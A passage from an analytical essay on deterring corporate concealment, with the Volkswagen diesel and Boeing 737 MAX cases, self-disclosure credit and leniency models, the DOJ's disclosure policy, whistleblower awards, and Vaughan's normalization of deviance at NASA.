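| Chief executive of Audi (Rupert Stadler) | Suspended sentence and a fine, 2023 |
| Chief executive of Volkswagen (Martin Winterkorn) | Trial provisionally terminated, 2025 |
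| Boeing chief technical pilot (Mark Forkner) | Acquitted, 2022 |
| Chief executive of Boeing (Dennis Muilenburg) | $1 million civil penalty, 2022 |

Schmidt earned about $170,000 a year. According to ProPublica, he claimed he learned of the cheating only in June 2015, though he admitted he had suspected it in 2013. His crime was helping to cover it up. The judge said he sometimes had to imprison "good people just making very, very bad decisions", and that the sentence was meant to deter others. Most of the people above Schmidt were in Germany, which generally does not extradite its citizens outside the European Union.

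German courts took much longer. The four convictions of May 2025 came almost four years after the trial began and nearly ten years after the scandal broke. Prosecutors had asked for between two and four years in prison (Connor 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*), so the longest sentence exceeded their request. The most senior of the four defendants received the shortest sentence. All four sentences are under appeal, and Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* reported on November 24, 2026, that the verdict was still not final. The last of the major trials opened that day against six more former managers and employees, with hearings scheduled until December 2028.

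Prosecutors originally accused eleven people in another of the trials, which was due to open that month. They dropped the cases against eight in return for payments, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert*. A manager who approved the software in 2006 could thus reach 2028 without a verdict. Discounted at 5 percent a year, a penalty 22 years away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

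Winterkorn may never be tried. American prosecutors indicted him in 2018 but cannot reach him in Germany. German prosecutors charged him with fraud, and with market manipulation for failing to tell investors about the software. The court provisionally dropped the market manipulation charge in 2021 and revived it two years later, according to DW's *Ex-CEO market manipulation trial to resume* (2023). His trial opened in September 2024 but stopped within weeks because of his health. On July 1, 2025, the court provisionally terminated it because he was 78 and unfit to stand trial. It can resume if he recovers, according to The Week's *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn* (2025), but had not resumed by November 2026. He denies responsibility.

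His civil liability has also been modest. According to Fassbach (2025), Volkswagen concluded that Winterkorn and Stadler had negligently failed to investigate signs of illegal software. In 2021 Winterkorn agreed to pay the company €11.2 million, less than he had earned in 2014 alone, and Stadler agreed to pay €4.1 million. The settlements totaled about €288 million, compared with Volkswagen's costs of more than €30 billion. The company's liability insurers were to pay €270 million of that total, or 94 percent.

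Even these sums are uncertain. According to Insurance Journal, Germany's highest civil court struck down the shareholders' approval of the insurers' part in September 2025 and sent the dispute over the two executives' payments back to a lower court because shareholders had not been allowed to ask about the executives' assets. Shareholders voted on revised terms in June 2026, and an investors' association has challenged that vote in court, according to the law firm ADVANT Beiten. In October 2026 the lower court ruled the approval of Stadler's settlement ineffective. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (2026) puts the damage attributed to him at around €300 million, more than 70 times what he had agreed to pay.

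Nobody at Boeing went to prison. Prosecutors charged only Forkner, and the jury took less than two hours to acquit him of four counts of wire fraud. Muilenburg was penalized for misleading investors after the crashes, not for anything Boeing had told the FAA. According to the SEC, he approved a press release in November 2018 that called the MAX as safe as any aircraft that had ever flown, although an internal review had already found that MCAS posed a safety problem, and after the second crash he said that nothing had gone wrong in the MAX's certification. He settled without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was less than 2 percent of the roughly $62 million in pay and benefits he received when he left Boeing in December 2019.

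### Blame in the middle

The outcomes support the complaint that personal liability falls mainly on middle managers. The convicted German managers see themselves as scapegoats, and the car-industry analyst Ferdinand Dudenhöffer used the same word in Fortune's *4 former Volkswagen managers convicted in ‘dieselgate’ emissions-cheating scandal* (2025). Winterkorn's 2014 pay was more than 100 times Schmidt's. If the people with the most to gain face the least risk, they can keep setting targets that subordinates can meet only by cheating.

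Punishing subordinates still has some value. A company can't hide a technical fact without the engineers who write the software and the employees who talk to regulators, and an engineer who fears prison has a reason to refuse. The head of diesel engine development was also a senior employee. But the threat of prison may not be enough, because prison is distant and unlikely, while a subordinate who refuses may lose the job at once.

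Cases stop at middle managers mainly because it is hard to prove what senior executives knew. Engineers write the emails and attend the technical meetings, while senior executives hear summaries. American prosecutors said that Schmidt and a colleague told Winterkorn about the cheating "in unmistakable terms" in July 2015, and German prosecutors alleged that he knew by May 2014. Winterkorn told the German parliament that he had never heard the term "defeat device" before the scandal broke. Such a dispute can depend on what someone said in a meeting ten years earlier. Prosecution is even harder in Germany because, as ProPublica explains, German law has no general offence of conspiracy and no offence of lying to regulators.

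If the law punishes only executives who know about wrongdoing, they have a reason not to find out. Suppose a chief executive has a 20 percent chance of conviction after reading a damaging test report, but a 2 percent chance after telling the staff to deal with such matters themselves. Not reading the report is then safer, and a heavier sentence increases the advantage. American courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors have to show that the defendant believed the fact was probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so a busy executive who merely asked few questions is usually safe from conviction.

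Britain's reasonable-steps test and the *Park* doctrine deal with executives who avoid information better than longer sentences would, because avoiding information may itself breach the duty the law imposes. But the penalties are small or rare. Long prison sentences would be hard to justify for someone who did not know about the wrongdoing, so lawmakers have to choose between a severe penalty that seldom reaches senior executives and a mild one that reaches them more often. Bans and the loss of deferred pay are a reasonable compromise, because they hurt senior executives most and need less proof than prison.

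Executives also argue that personal liability will drive capable people away or make them too cautious. Polinsky and Shavell accept part of this argument. In their example, the company has to pay each employee an extra $1,000 for bearing a 1 percent risk of a $100,000 fine. Fear of a mistaken verdict can make companies too cautious, and it can also lead individuals to avoid worthwhile activities, especially if they dislike risk. Insurance would reassure them but weaken their incentives.

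These drawbacks should be fairly small for a duty to report known facts, but they are larger where an executive answers for thousands of other people's reports. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, evaluated the senior managers regime in 2020, most of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. But firms may flatter their supervisor, and a survey of people who took the jobs provides little evidence about those who turned them down.

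## Rewards for reporting: self-disclosure credit, leniency and whistleblower awards

Fines and prison sentences can deter concealment only if someone uncovers it, and the people best placed to uncover it usually work for the company. Governments therefore reduce the penalty for a company that reports itself, spare the first member of a cartel to confess, and pay employees who report wrongdoing a share of the fine. In each case they give up part of the sanction S in the hope of raising the chance of detection p.

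### When a company will report itself

A company that has broken the law and stays silent loses p × S on average. If it reports, it pays a reduced penalty r for certain. As Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed, a risk-neutral offender reports when

r ≤ p × S.

The discount must therefore be at least 1 − p of the full penalty, where p is the chance of discovery. That means at least 70 percent if the chance is 30 percent, and at least 90 percent if it is 10 percent. The discount should be large for an offender who confesses before investigators have any evidence and small for one who confesses when the case is nearly complete.

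Such discounts need not weaken deterrence. If r equals p × S, the average penalty for breaking the law is the same as before, so the same companies break it, but the regulator no longer has to investigate those that have reported.

Suppose a regulator can inspect 20 of 100 companies a year, and 40 of the 100 are breaking a rule. Without reports, each company has a 20 percent chance of inspection. If the full penalty is $50 million, a violator will report if the reduced penalty is no more than $10 million. Once all 40 have reported, the regulator can spread its 20 inspections over the other 60, and the chance of catching a company that stays silent rises to 33 percent. The regulator can then raise the penalty for a reported violation to nearly $17 million. At that penalty, some companies would obey the rule and return to the inspection pool, so the chance of inspection would settle between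 20 and 33 percent, an increase that requires no new inspectors.

Kaplow and Shavell add that early reporting of harms such as toxic spills can limit the damage. But they thought the penalty discounts for reporting were often too small, even where offenders had a good chance of escaping detection. In Harford's model, the penalty for false reports instead encourages disclosure by raising the penalty for concealment.

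### Why a company may prefer not to look

A company has to find a violation before reporting it. American law generally holds companies liable for crimes that employees commit on the job, even against express orders, if the employees meant to benefit the company. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, explained how this can discourage a company from policing itself. Monitoring and internal investigations reduce the company's liability by deterring some employees, but they also increase it by producing evidence of the violations that happen anyway.

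Suppose a company has a 40 percent chance of a violation each year, a 10 percent chance of punishment if one occurs, and a $50 million sanction. Its expected loss is $2 million. An audit team would cut the chance of a violation to 20 percent, but its files and interviews would raise the chance of punishment to 50 percent. The audits would halve the expected number of violations but raise the company's expected loss by $3 million, to $5 million, even before it paid the auditors.

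If prosecutors take 75 percent off the penalty for a company that audits itself and reports what it finds, the expected loss falls to $1.25 million. The audits are then worthwhile if they cost less than $750,000. With a discount of 60 percent or less, this company would not set up the team.

Credit also makes a company's warnings to its staff more believable. A board may promise to report anyone who falsifies a test, but once someone has, the company may be better off keeping quiet, and employees know that. Arlen and Kraakman favoured high penalties with reductions for companies that monitor, investigate and report. Even a company that did everything required would owe a substantial penalty, equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection, so it would keep trying to prevent violations. They thought both the federal Sentencing Guidelines and the laws shielding companies' environmental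 audits in at least 18 states fell short of this.

### How credit can make a violation pay

The invented company from earlier sections gains $10 million by hiding a defect and loses $50 million if someone discovers it. Suppose a manager hid the defect to earn a bonus, and the directors have just found out. If the chance of discovery is 30 percent, silence costs the company $15 million on average. Reporting at the full penalty would cost $50 million, so the directors have a financial reason to keep quiet. A 75 percent discount reduces the cost of reporting to $12.5 million, so they report. That is still more than the $10 million the company gained, so it could not have profited by planning to hide the defect and then report it.

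At a 10 percent chance of discovery, staying silent costs a company only $5 million on average, so a 75 percent discount is too small to make reporting worthwhile. A 92 percent discount is enough because it lowers the cost of reporting to $4 million. But a company could then hide a defect deliberately, earn $10 million, report itself, pay $4 million and keep $6 million. That is $1 million more than it would have made on average by staying silent, so the discount that encourages reporting also makes the violation more profitable.

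To get a report without rewarding the violation, the reduced penalty has to be larger than the gain but smaller than the expected cost of silence:

G < r < p × S.

| Chance of discovery | Average cost of silence ($ million) | Reduced penalties that meet both conditions ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | None |
| 20% | 10 | None |
| 30% | 15 | Between 10 and 15 |
| 50% | 25 | Between 10 and 25 |

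When p is below this company's break-even probability of 20 percent, concealment is profitable, and the government can set a penalty low enough to get the report or high enough to take back the gain, but not both. Credit is therefore most useful against violations that were never in the company's interest, such as those that managers commit for their own benefit.

A sensible policy has to refuse credit for last-minute confessions, because that credit can make concealment profitable. At a 30 percent chance of discovery, concealment loses the company $5 million on average. If the company could always see investigators coming and report just in time for the 75 percent discount, it would pay $12.5 million in 30 percent of cases, or $3.75 million on average. Concealment would then earn it $6.25 million on average.

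### The Justice Department's policy

Federal prosecutors first set out formal terms for companies that report foreign bribery in 2016. According to *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026), a company that reported itself could get up to 50 percent off its fine, and one that only cooperated could get up to 25 percent. In 2023 the Criminal Division raised these limits to 75 and 50 percent and applied them to all its corporate cases. In May 2025 it guaranteed that it would not prosecute a company that met every condition. On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice extended the policy to all federal corporate crime except antitrust.

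The 2025 version of the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* sets the conditions, which have changed little since. The company must report voluntarily, cooperate fully and correct the problem promptly, and the case must not involve aggravating circumstances, such as severe harm or misconduct throughout the company. Full cooperation includes identifying everyone responsible, whatever their rank, so the policy also raises a manager's chance of punishment. A company that qualifies must still give up its gain and compensate victims, and the department publishes the decision.

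| What the company did | Terms from May 2025 | Terms from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Met every condition | No prosecution | No prosecution |
| Reported in good faith but too late, or had aggravating circumstances | 75% off the lowest fine in the range | 50 to 75% off |
| Cooperated only after discovery | Up to 50% off | Up to 50% off |

Companies in the middle row, which prosecutors call a "near miss", normally get a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, without an independent monitor. Cleary Gottlieb's memo *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) identifies the lower discount as the main change to these terms. A company that reports imperfectly may now get no more off its fine than one that waited to be caught. The 2026 version is also stricter about past offences. It counts any criminal settlement from the previous five years, and a settlement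 over similar misconduct from any year. The 2025 version counted only similar misconduct in the previous five years.

To count as voluntary, a report must reach the department before the department knows about the misconduct and before there is an imminent threat of exposure. The company must also prove that it reported reasonably soon after finding out. An official said in 2023 that prosecutors had generally accepted delays of up to six months. That year they decided that the chemical company Albemarle had waited too long, at about nine months, but still gave it 45 percent off for cooperating and reforming. If an employee complains both to the company and to the department, the company can still qualify by reporting within 120 days of the internal complaint.

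Two of the rules could limit the credit a company gets for disclosing technical concealment. Andrews and colleagues note that telling only a regulator will generally not qualify, although prosecutors can make an exception for a good-faith report. A carmaker that corrected a false crash report with only the road-safety agency might therefore get no guarantee. The law firm McDermott's memo *DOJ incentivizes corporate self-disclosures in first uniform policy* adds that a company already obliged to disclose the misconduct gets only the near-miss terms. The 2025 text applied this rule only to a duty to tell the Justice Department. If that limit still applies, a duty to tell a safety regulator would not disqualify the company.

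The discounts may be too small to encourage reporting. Suppose the invented company's lowest possible fine is $10 million. If it reports and qualifies, it gives up its $10 million gain. If it stays silent and cooperates once caught, it gives up the gain and pays half the fine, for a total of $15 million. It should therefore report only if the chance of discovery is above 67 percent. If prosecution would also cost it $35 million in lost contracts that it could keep by reporting, the threshold falls to 20 percent. The policy therefore depends heavily on consequences other than the fine. Some of those may also follow a report, because customers and private plaintiffs can read the published decision.

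Defence lawyers describe the choice similarly. Andrews and colleagues write that some companies forgo the credit because the department may never find out, and because they could still earn a meaningful discount if it did. They also mention doubts about jurisdiction, time limits on prosecution and the government's current priorities. Lawyers have an interest in making the decision look difficult, but they also advise the companies that make it. In Europe, Auriol and colleagues found that authorities offered leniency without the predictability deterrence requires.

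### Volkswagen and Boeing: credit after discovery

Neither Volkswagen nor Boeing reported itself before investigators had reason to ask questions, so their cases show only how much credit a company can get for cooperating afterwards. Prosecutors took about 20 percent, or $3.4 billion, off the lowest fine in Volkswagen's range despite its long cover-up. Three months earlier, the aircraft maker Embraer had received the same percentage reduction in a bribery case after cooperating, though it had neither reported itself nor fully corrected the problem.

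Boeing's credit came through a lower culpability score rather than a percentage discount. Without the credit, the score would have been 7 instead of 5 and the minimum fine $341 million, so it saved Boeing $97 million, or 29 percent. Boeing received this credit although its cooperation started late. The 2021 agreement records that its response frustrated the investigation for the first six months.

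Discounts for companies that have already been caught weaken the incentive to report, because they lower the penalty S that a silent company expects. If every offender can count on 20 percent off after discovery, the expected penalty for silence falls by 20 percent, and the discount for reporting has to grow to compensate. Prosecutors may still need to offer these discounts, because without a company's help they might take years longer to build a case, or fail to prove it.

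### Antitrust leniency: only the first to report escapes

Any member of a cartel can expose the others, so antitrust authorities give full immunity only to the first one that confesses. The Justice Department introduced such a programme in 1978 and substantially revised it in 1993, and the European Commission has a similar one.

Suppose each member of a cartel would be fined $100 million if caught, and expects another $15 million in profit if the cartel continues. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the expected fine is $10 million, which is less than the profit, so nobody confesses. Now suppose one member thinks there is also a 20 percent chance that another will confess first. This distrust raises its chance of punishment to 28 percent and its expected fine to $28 million, without any more inspections. Confessing first would cost it only the $15 million in future profit, so confessing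 is now the better choice.

The three carmakers that had coordinated the size of their emissions-fluid tanks were in this position once Volkswagen's test-cheating software became public. Daimler confessed first and paid no fine, while Volkswagen came forward seven months later and got only a partial reduction for cooperating.

Self-disclosure credit is risky because a company could break the law, report itself and pay nothing. Daimler could not have planned on this outcome when the coordination began, because if each of the three companies was equally likely to confess first, each had a two-in-three chance of being too late. A company that conceals something alone doesn't have to confess before an accomplice does, so it can exploit a large discount more easily.

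Research on cartels suggests that leniency works. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) studied 20 years of American cartel prosecutions. The number of cartels discovered jumped after the 1993 leniency reform and then fell below its earlier level, as one would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Miller estimated from his model that the reform raised the detection rate by 62 percent and cut the formation of new cartels by 59 percent. Undiscovered cartels do not appear in the data, so these estimates depend on the model's assumptions about them.

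Researchers can count every cartel in a laboratory experiment. In the experiment reported in *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012), participants played sellers who could agree on prices and report each other. Leniency reduced the number of cartels more than fines alone did, but the cartels that survived became more stable. Prices fell only when the experimenters also paid participants for reporting, and participants then reported cartels systematically. People playing for small sums may behave differently from executives, but the result supports offering rewards rather than leniency alone.

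### Paying employees to come forward

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The award is 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, so a $50 million sanction, if collected in full, yields an award of $5 million to $15 million. An engineer who expects to lose $1 million in future earnings by reporting would need more than a 20 percent chance of the smaller award to expect a net gain.

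When awards are a percentage of the fine, small fines also make detection less likely, because employees gain less by reporting. If the SEC's percentages had applied to Cruise's $2 million in fines, an employee could have earned at most $600,000. The award has to stay below the sanction, however, or an employee and the company could agree to break the law, collect the award and share the difference.

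Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, report that the SEC's whistleblower programme brought in more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. In fiscal 2024 the SEC received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people, or about one for every 530 tips. This ratio is rough because awards usually relate to tips from earlier years and most tips produce no result. But critics say the 30 to 50 staff who sort tips are far too few, and an employee who doubts that anyone will read a tip has less reason to send it.

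Tips seem to lead to heavier penalties. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Andrew Call and colleagues (2018) found that cases involving a whistleblower had higher fines and longer prison sentences, and that enforcement began sooner. Employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, so the whistleblowers may not have caused the whole difference.

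The SEC's programme covers violations of securities law, and hiding a test result may or may not be one. NHTSA has a similar programme for road safety, and in 2021 it awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported the company's handling of engine defects.

Under the False Claims Act, a private person can also sue a company that has defrauded the federal government, in what is called a *qui tam* suit, and keep part of the proceeds, usually 15 to 25 percent if the government joins the case. Dyck, Morse and Zingales used these suits to test whether money motivates whistleblowers. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where the government is a major customer and the suits are often possible, but only 14 percent in industries where the suits are less likely. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. The Act is of limited use against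 technical concealment because it covers deceiving a regulator only if the government also lost money.

### What thirty whistleblowers had in common

Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers to inform the design of a whistleblower programme for AI companies. They chose the 30 at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers and used news reports, interviews and academic articles to reconstruct their cases, which dated from 1978 to 2020. At least 27 had worked for the organisation they reported. Half complained first to someone inside it, but at least 83 percent eventually went outside. In the 19 cases of continuing misconduct with a known end date, the misconduct had typically lasted about three years.

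At least 26 of the 30 (87 percent) appeared to act partly for moral reasons. Ten also had a grudge and eight had a financial motive. Employers or others retaliated against 17 to 20 of the 30 (57 to 67 percent); the higher figure includes cases where the evidence was unclear. At least six lost their jobs unjustly, and four received death threats.

Only four of the 30 used a procedure that could have paid them, so these findings do not show that money is unimportant. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report. The review also found conflicting evidence on whether payment weakens moral motives.

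The sample also contains only people whose complaints succeeded and became well known. Retaliation makes a case more newsworthy, so the rate of retaliation among all whistleblowers could be lower. But the sample leaves out everyone who saw the same misconduct and kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs, who are the people an award or a ban on retaliation would have to persuade. Beri and Baker tried to allow for this by looking at colleagues who had stayed silent, but public sources contain little information about them.

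### When discovery is very unlikely

Self-disclosure credit works badly when p is close to zero. At a 1 percent chance of discovery, a $50 million sanction has an expected cost of $500,000. A company that reports has to pay for lawyers and an internal investigation, which regularly cost millions of dollars according to Steptoe's *Recalibrating the Disclosure Decision*, another law firm's analysis. If these come to c, the company reports only when

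r + c < p × S.

If c is $2 million, this company would stay silent even if the government waived the entire penalty. The firm's lawyers criticise the 2026 policy for largely ignoring the cost of disclosure and the odds that the government would have found out anyway.

A much larger S would help in principle. Very high penalties for late reports may help explain why so many chemical companies took up the EPA's 1991 amnesty, even though they had apparently seen little risk in staying silent. The government could instead pay companies to report, but Arlen and Kraakman rejected this because a company might profit from both the violation and the report.

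Awards to employees have an advantage here because they do not rely on the government finding the violation by itself; an employee with good evidence can reveal it. If each person who knows a secret had an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, a secret shared by 100 people would have an 87 percent chance of getting out, compared with about 10 percent for one shared by five. In practice the chances are not independent, because colleagues share loyalties and fears, as the silence at Cruise suggests.

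## Organisational pressure and the limits of the rational-choice model

Discounts and awards for reporting work only if somebody knows there is a violation to report. Deterrence theory similarly assumes that somebody recognised the violation and compared the gain with the likely penalty. Many sociologists doubt that this happens often. If nobody makes the comparison, raising the odds of detection or the size of the penalty won't change what the company does.

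In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that regulators rely too heavily on the image of the manager as an "amoral calculator". She cites a study of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, only two of which showed any careful weighing of costs and benefits. Her main evidence is the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and all seven people aboard.

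### How NASA came to accept the damage

Vaughan used interviews and an archive of more than 200,000 documents to reconstruct the decisions made from 1977 onwards that led up to the Challenger accident, and found that the managers had followed NASA's rules. This contradicted the first explanation of the accident, which fitted the economic theory well. According to that explanation, managers ignored their engineers and broke safety rules to keep to the schedule because the shuttle programme needed frequent launches to earn money from commercial satellites.

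The accident began in one of the two solid rocket boosters, where rubber O-rings should have held back hot gas. Engineers had originally predicted no damage to the boosters. Vaughan describes how they came to accept it:

1. After a flight, they found unexpected damage and treated it as an increased risk.
2. They traced the damage to a cause that seemed peculiar to that flight and fixed it. At one point they added heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.
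3. Tests and calculations persuaded them that the boosters could tolerate that much damage, so they classed it as an "acceptable risk" and recommended flying.
4. The next flights came back undamaged, which seemed to confirm their judgement.
5. When new damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, and no longer with the original prediction of none.

Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Each decision looked reasonable, and each moved the limit a little. Stopping for long tests would have disrupted the schedule, and both engineers and managers had come to see keeping to it as part of doing the job properly. Senior reviewers could have noticed the trend, but the shuttle had 60 million parts and they depended on what each team told them.

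On the evening before Challenger's launch, 34 people at three sites held a conference call about the forecast of unusually cold weather. Engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching, but they had prepared their charts in a hurry and NASA managers found errors in them. The company's managers then left the call, overruled their engineers and returned to recommend launching. NASA never learned that the engineers still objected. A chart of temperature against damage on all earlier flights would have shown the danger, but nobody drew one until after the accident.

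### What this means for deterrence

Vaughan concluded that Challenger was a case of "mistake, not misconduct". People who do not realise they are committing a violation do not weigh its penalty, so a larger fine or a longer sentence could not have affected the decision to launch. She also argues that punishing individuals leaves their successors in the same circumstances, and that a heavy fine can worsen the financial pressure that encouraged the violation.

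Challenger is not itself a case of concealment, since nobody at NASA broke a rule. But Vaughan thinks the same process helps explain real offences, such as price-fixing by American executives in the heavy electrical equipment industry. The executives knew it was illegal but regarded it as normal in their industry. This is a weaker form of normalized deviance. Unlike NASA's engineers, the executives had a penalty to consider, even if they felt no guilt, so a larger or more likely penalty might have stopped them.

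### Volkswagen: habit, fear and deleted emails

Volkswagen's cheating software already existed when its engineers began adapting it for American cars. ProPublica reports that Audi had developed a version as early as 1999 and used it in diesel SUVs in Europe from 2004 to 2006. Two teams in different cities, working on different engines, each adapted it for the United States, and Porsche adopted it in 2011. By then, an engineer joining the project would have found a technique that colleagues had used for years without trouble.

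Admitting failure was also risky. Ferdinand Piëch, who chaired the supervisory board, boasted of his willingness to fire executives who did not deliver quickly. Winterkorn, the chief executive, planned to triple American sales within ten years and relied on diesels to do it. ProPublica suggests that the fraud may have started with a small group of engineers who were afraid to tell superiors like these that they could not meet both the company's goals and the legal limit.

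But many employees clearly knew or suspected that the software was illegal. In January 2008 members of the Audi team warned managers that it was "highly problematic in the U.S.", and that July a certification specialist called it "indefensible". In late 2013 an engineer sent senior colleagues a presentation about the software and advised them to delete it after downloading. That month Schmidt, the engineer who later went to prison, asked for his group's names to be removed from the cover page of another presentation in case the authorities obtained it. In August 2015 a company lawyer announced that employees would have to start preserving documents on September 1, and about 40 engineers started deleting files. By contrast, NASA's engineers recorded their decisions to accept the booster damage and defended them in formal reviews.

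The threat of punishment therefore did affect behaviour at Volkswagen, but it led people to destroy evidence when it should have led them to stop. Malik's model, in which offenders spend money to lower their chance of being caught, describes this better than Vaughan's. Habit and fear can explain why engineers used the software and why other teams copied it, but not why people deleted evidence.

### Boeing: schedule pressure and internal messages

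Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with Airbus, and the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report describes heavy pressure to control costs and keep to the schedule. Some Boeing employees check designs on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of complaining about it.

The committee also found the minutes of a meeting in June 2013, three years before Forkner noticed MCAS operating at low speed. Employees had noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might require more certification work and more pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as part of an existing system and to use the name MCAS only internally. They had evidently considered the consequences of openness, although they may have seen the decision as a choice of label that carried no penalty.

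Other messages show more awareness, including Forkner's remark that he had lied to the regulators. In 2018 another employee wrote that God had still not forgiven him for the "covering up" he had done the year before, apparently in dealings with the FAA.

Vaughan's account is more convincing for the design of MCAS and for Boeing's factories. Engineers assumed that pilots would correct a false activation within seconds, and kept that assumption when they extended the system to low speeds. Different offices at the FAA each had part of the information, much as NASA's reviewers did. In the factories, false stamping continued after Boeing's first fine, which had not given mechanics any more time to finish the work.

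### Asking managers how they decide

Researchers can rarely watch managers decide to break the law, so they usually ask managers about invented cases. In *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013) described a manager who either defied an order from the Environmental Protection Agency or released toxic waste, and asked experienced managers how likely they were to do the same. The answer was "no chance at all" in 82 percent of responses about toxic waste and 58 percent of those about the order.

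Managers were less willing to offend if they thought legal punishment was likely and severe, or if they expected to lose their job or their colleagues' respect when the company found out. With the other factors controlled for, a one-unit rise on the researchers' scale of legal risk cut the odds of being willing to offend by 43 percent, and a one-unit rise on the scale of informal risk cut them by 51 percent. Each extra point of expected career benefit, on a scale from 0 to 10, raised the odds by 22 percent. Hotlines, random audits and ethics training made no significant difference, and neither did telling readers that the company was in economic decline or losing ground to foreign competitors.

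These results support Becker's theory fairly well, though colleagues' opinions matter at least as much as the law. Simpson and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson in which the effect of legal threats depended partly on participants' own morality.

Vaughan had already objected to this kind of experiment. The researchers tell participants that the act is a violation and draw attention to its consequences, which rarely happens at work. The answers show how managers weigh a penalty once they have recognised a violation, but not how often they recognise one. Reading that a company is in trouble also reproduces little of the pressure of working there.

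Eugene Soltes, a Harvard professor who studied under Becker, spent seven years talking and writing to nearly 50 convicted executives. He told ProMarket that he had expected to find careful calculation but mostly found little reflection. For example, Sam Waksal, who ran the drug company ImClone and was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, received bad test results and told his daughter to sell her shares, worth a couple of million. Regulators routinely look for such trades, so even a rough calculation should have stopped him. Soltes thinks that executives like Waksal do not feel the harm they do because the victims are distant, just as someone who would never take $5 from a wallet may take $5,000 from a stranger's retirement account.

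Soltes met only people the authorities had caught, and people who weigh the risks carefully may be better at avoiding capture. Convicted executives also have a reason to describe their crimes as thoughtless. Soltes points out that Becker meant his model to predict behaviour, not to describe what goes through an offender's mind.

### Strict standards and competition

Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017) describes research by Kejia Hu and Sunil Chopra on industry-wide pressure. They used roadside measurements of nitrogen oxides from 288,350 vehicles in Europe between 2000 and 2012, when the European Union repeatedly tightened its limits. For every 1 percent that the standard tightened, the probability of misconduct rose by 1.72 percent. For example, a 10 percent tighter standard would raise a 20 percent probability of misconduct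 to about 23 percent. Competition also increased misconduct, but its combined effect was about half as large.

The 1.72 figure comes from a working paper. The published version, *The Effect of Tightening Standards on Automakers' Non-compliance* (Hu, Chopra and Chen, 2021), used a different method and data on 148,837 vehicles. It confirmed that tighter standards cause more non-compliance when monitoring is ineffective. Both versions measure emissions on the road, so a car above the limit does not necessarily indicate fraud. Chopra distinguished carmakers that tried and failed to meet the standard from Volkswagen, which exploited the test's weakness.

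European carmakers responded to fuel-economy rules in a similar way. VoxEU's *The welfare impact of emission standards on the EU automobile market* estimates that about 65 percent of the improvement shown in laboratory tests since the policy began was false.

This research is often cited as evidence of pressure, but it also supports the economic model. A stricter limit costs more to meet, so the gain from violating it grows while the penalty stays the same. Carmakers in the Kellogg study tended to meet the limits on expensive cars, whose profit margins could absorb the cost, and on low-powered cars, whose buyers cared less about performance. They failed to meet them where compliance would have cost the most, which is how a company weighing gains against losses would behave.

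### The economists' reply

Economists can accept most of the evidence about culture and still defend the rational-choice model. Pressure from a superior works because the superior controls pay and promotion. Employees stay silent because they may lose their jobs for speaking up, while hiding a problem is rarely punished. Even an industry's bad habits can have a financial explanation. Alé-Chilet and colleagues found that carmakers lowered their expected penalties by violating the rules together.

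Gradual normalization can also reflect what people learn about the odds of detection. Suppose a manager knows of five violations, one of which the regulator caught, and so estimates the chance of detection at 20 percent. If five more go undetected, the estimate falls to 10 percent, and after another fifteen it is 4 percent. A violation that looked too risky at first now seems safe, although the true odds may not have changed. If the regulator catches the next one, the estimate rises to 2 in 26, or about 8 percent. On this view, people who have got used to a violation still respond to the threat of punishment, but they underestimate it.

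The philosopher Joseph Heath challenges this reply in *The VW scandal and corporate crime* (In Due Course). He argues that the desire for profit is too common to explain why only some companies break the law. Offences cluster in certain industries and firms, and can persist after the staff have changed completely. Heath attributes this partly to subcultures that resist regulation. An economist could answer that new staff face the same incentives, and that some companies find compliance more expensive than others. Hu and colleagues did find more non-compliance among carmakers with less advanced emissions technology.

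Several observations could help to tell calculation from normalized deviance in its strong form, where people no longer see a violation.

| What to look at | If people calculate | If they see no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Response to higher penalties | Violations fall | Little changes until someone identifies the practice as a violation |
| Internal records | Employees disguise or delete them | Employees keep them openly |
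| Where violations occur | Where compliance costs most relative to profit | Where a team has done the same thing before |
| Pay and targets change, but the staff stay | The practice declines | The practice continues |

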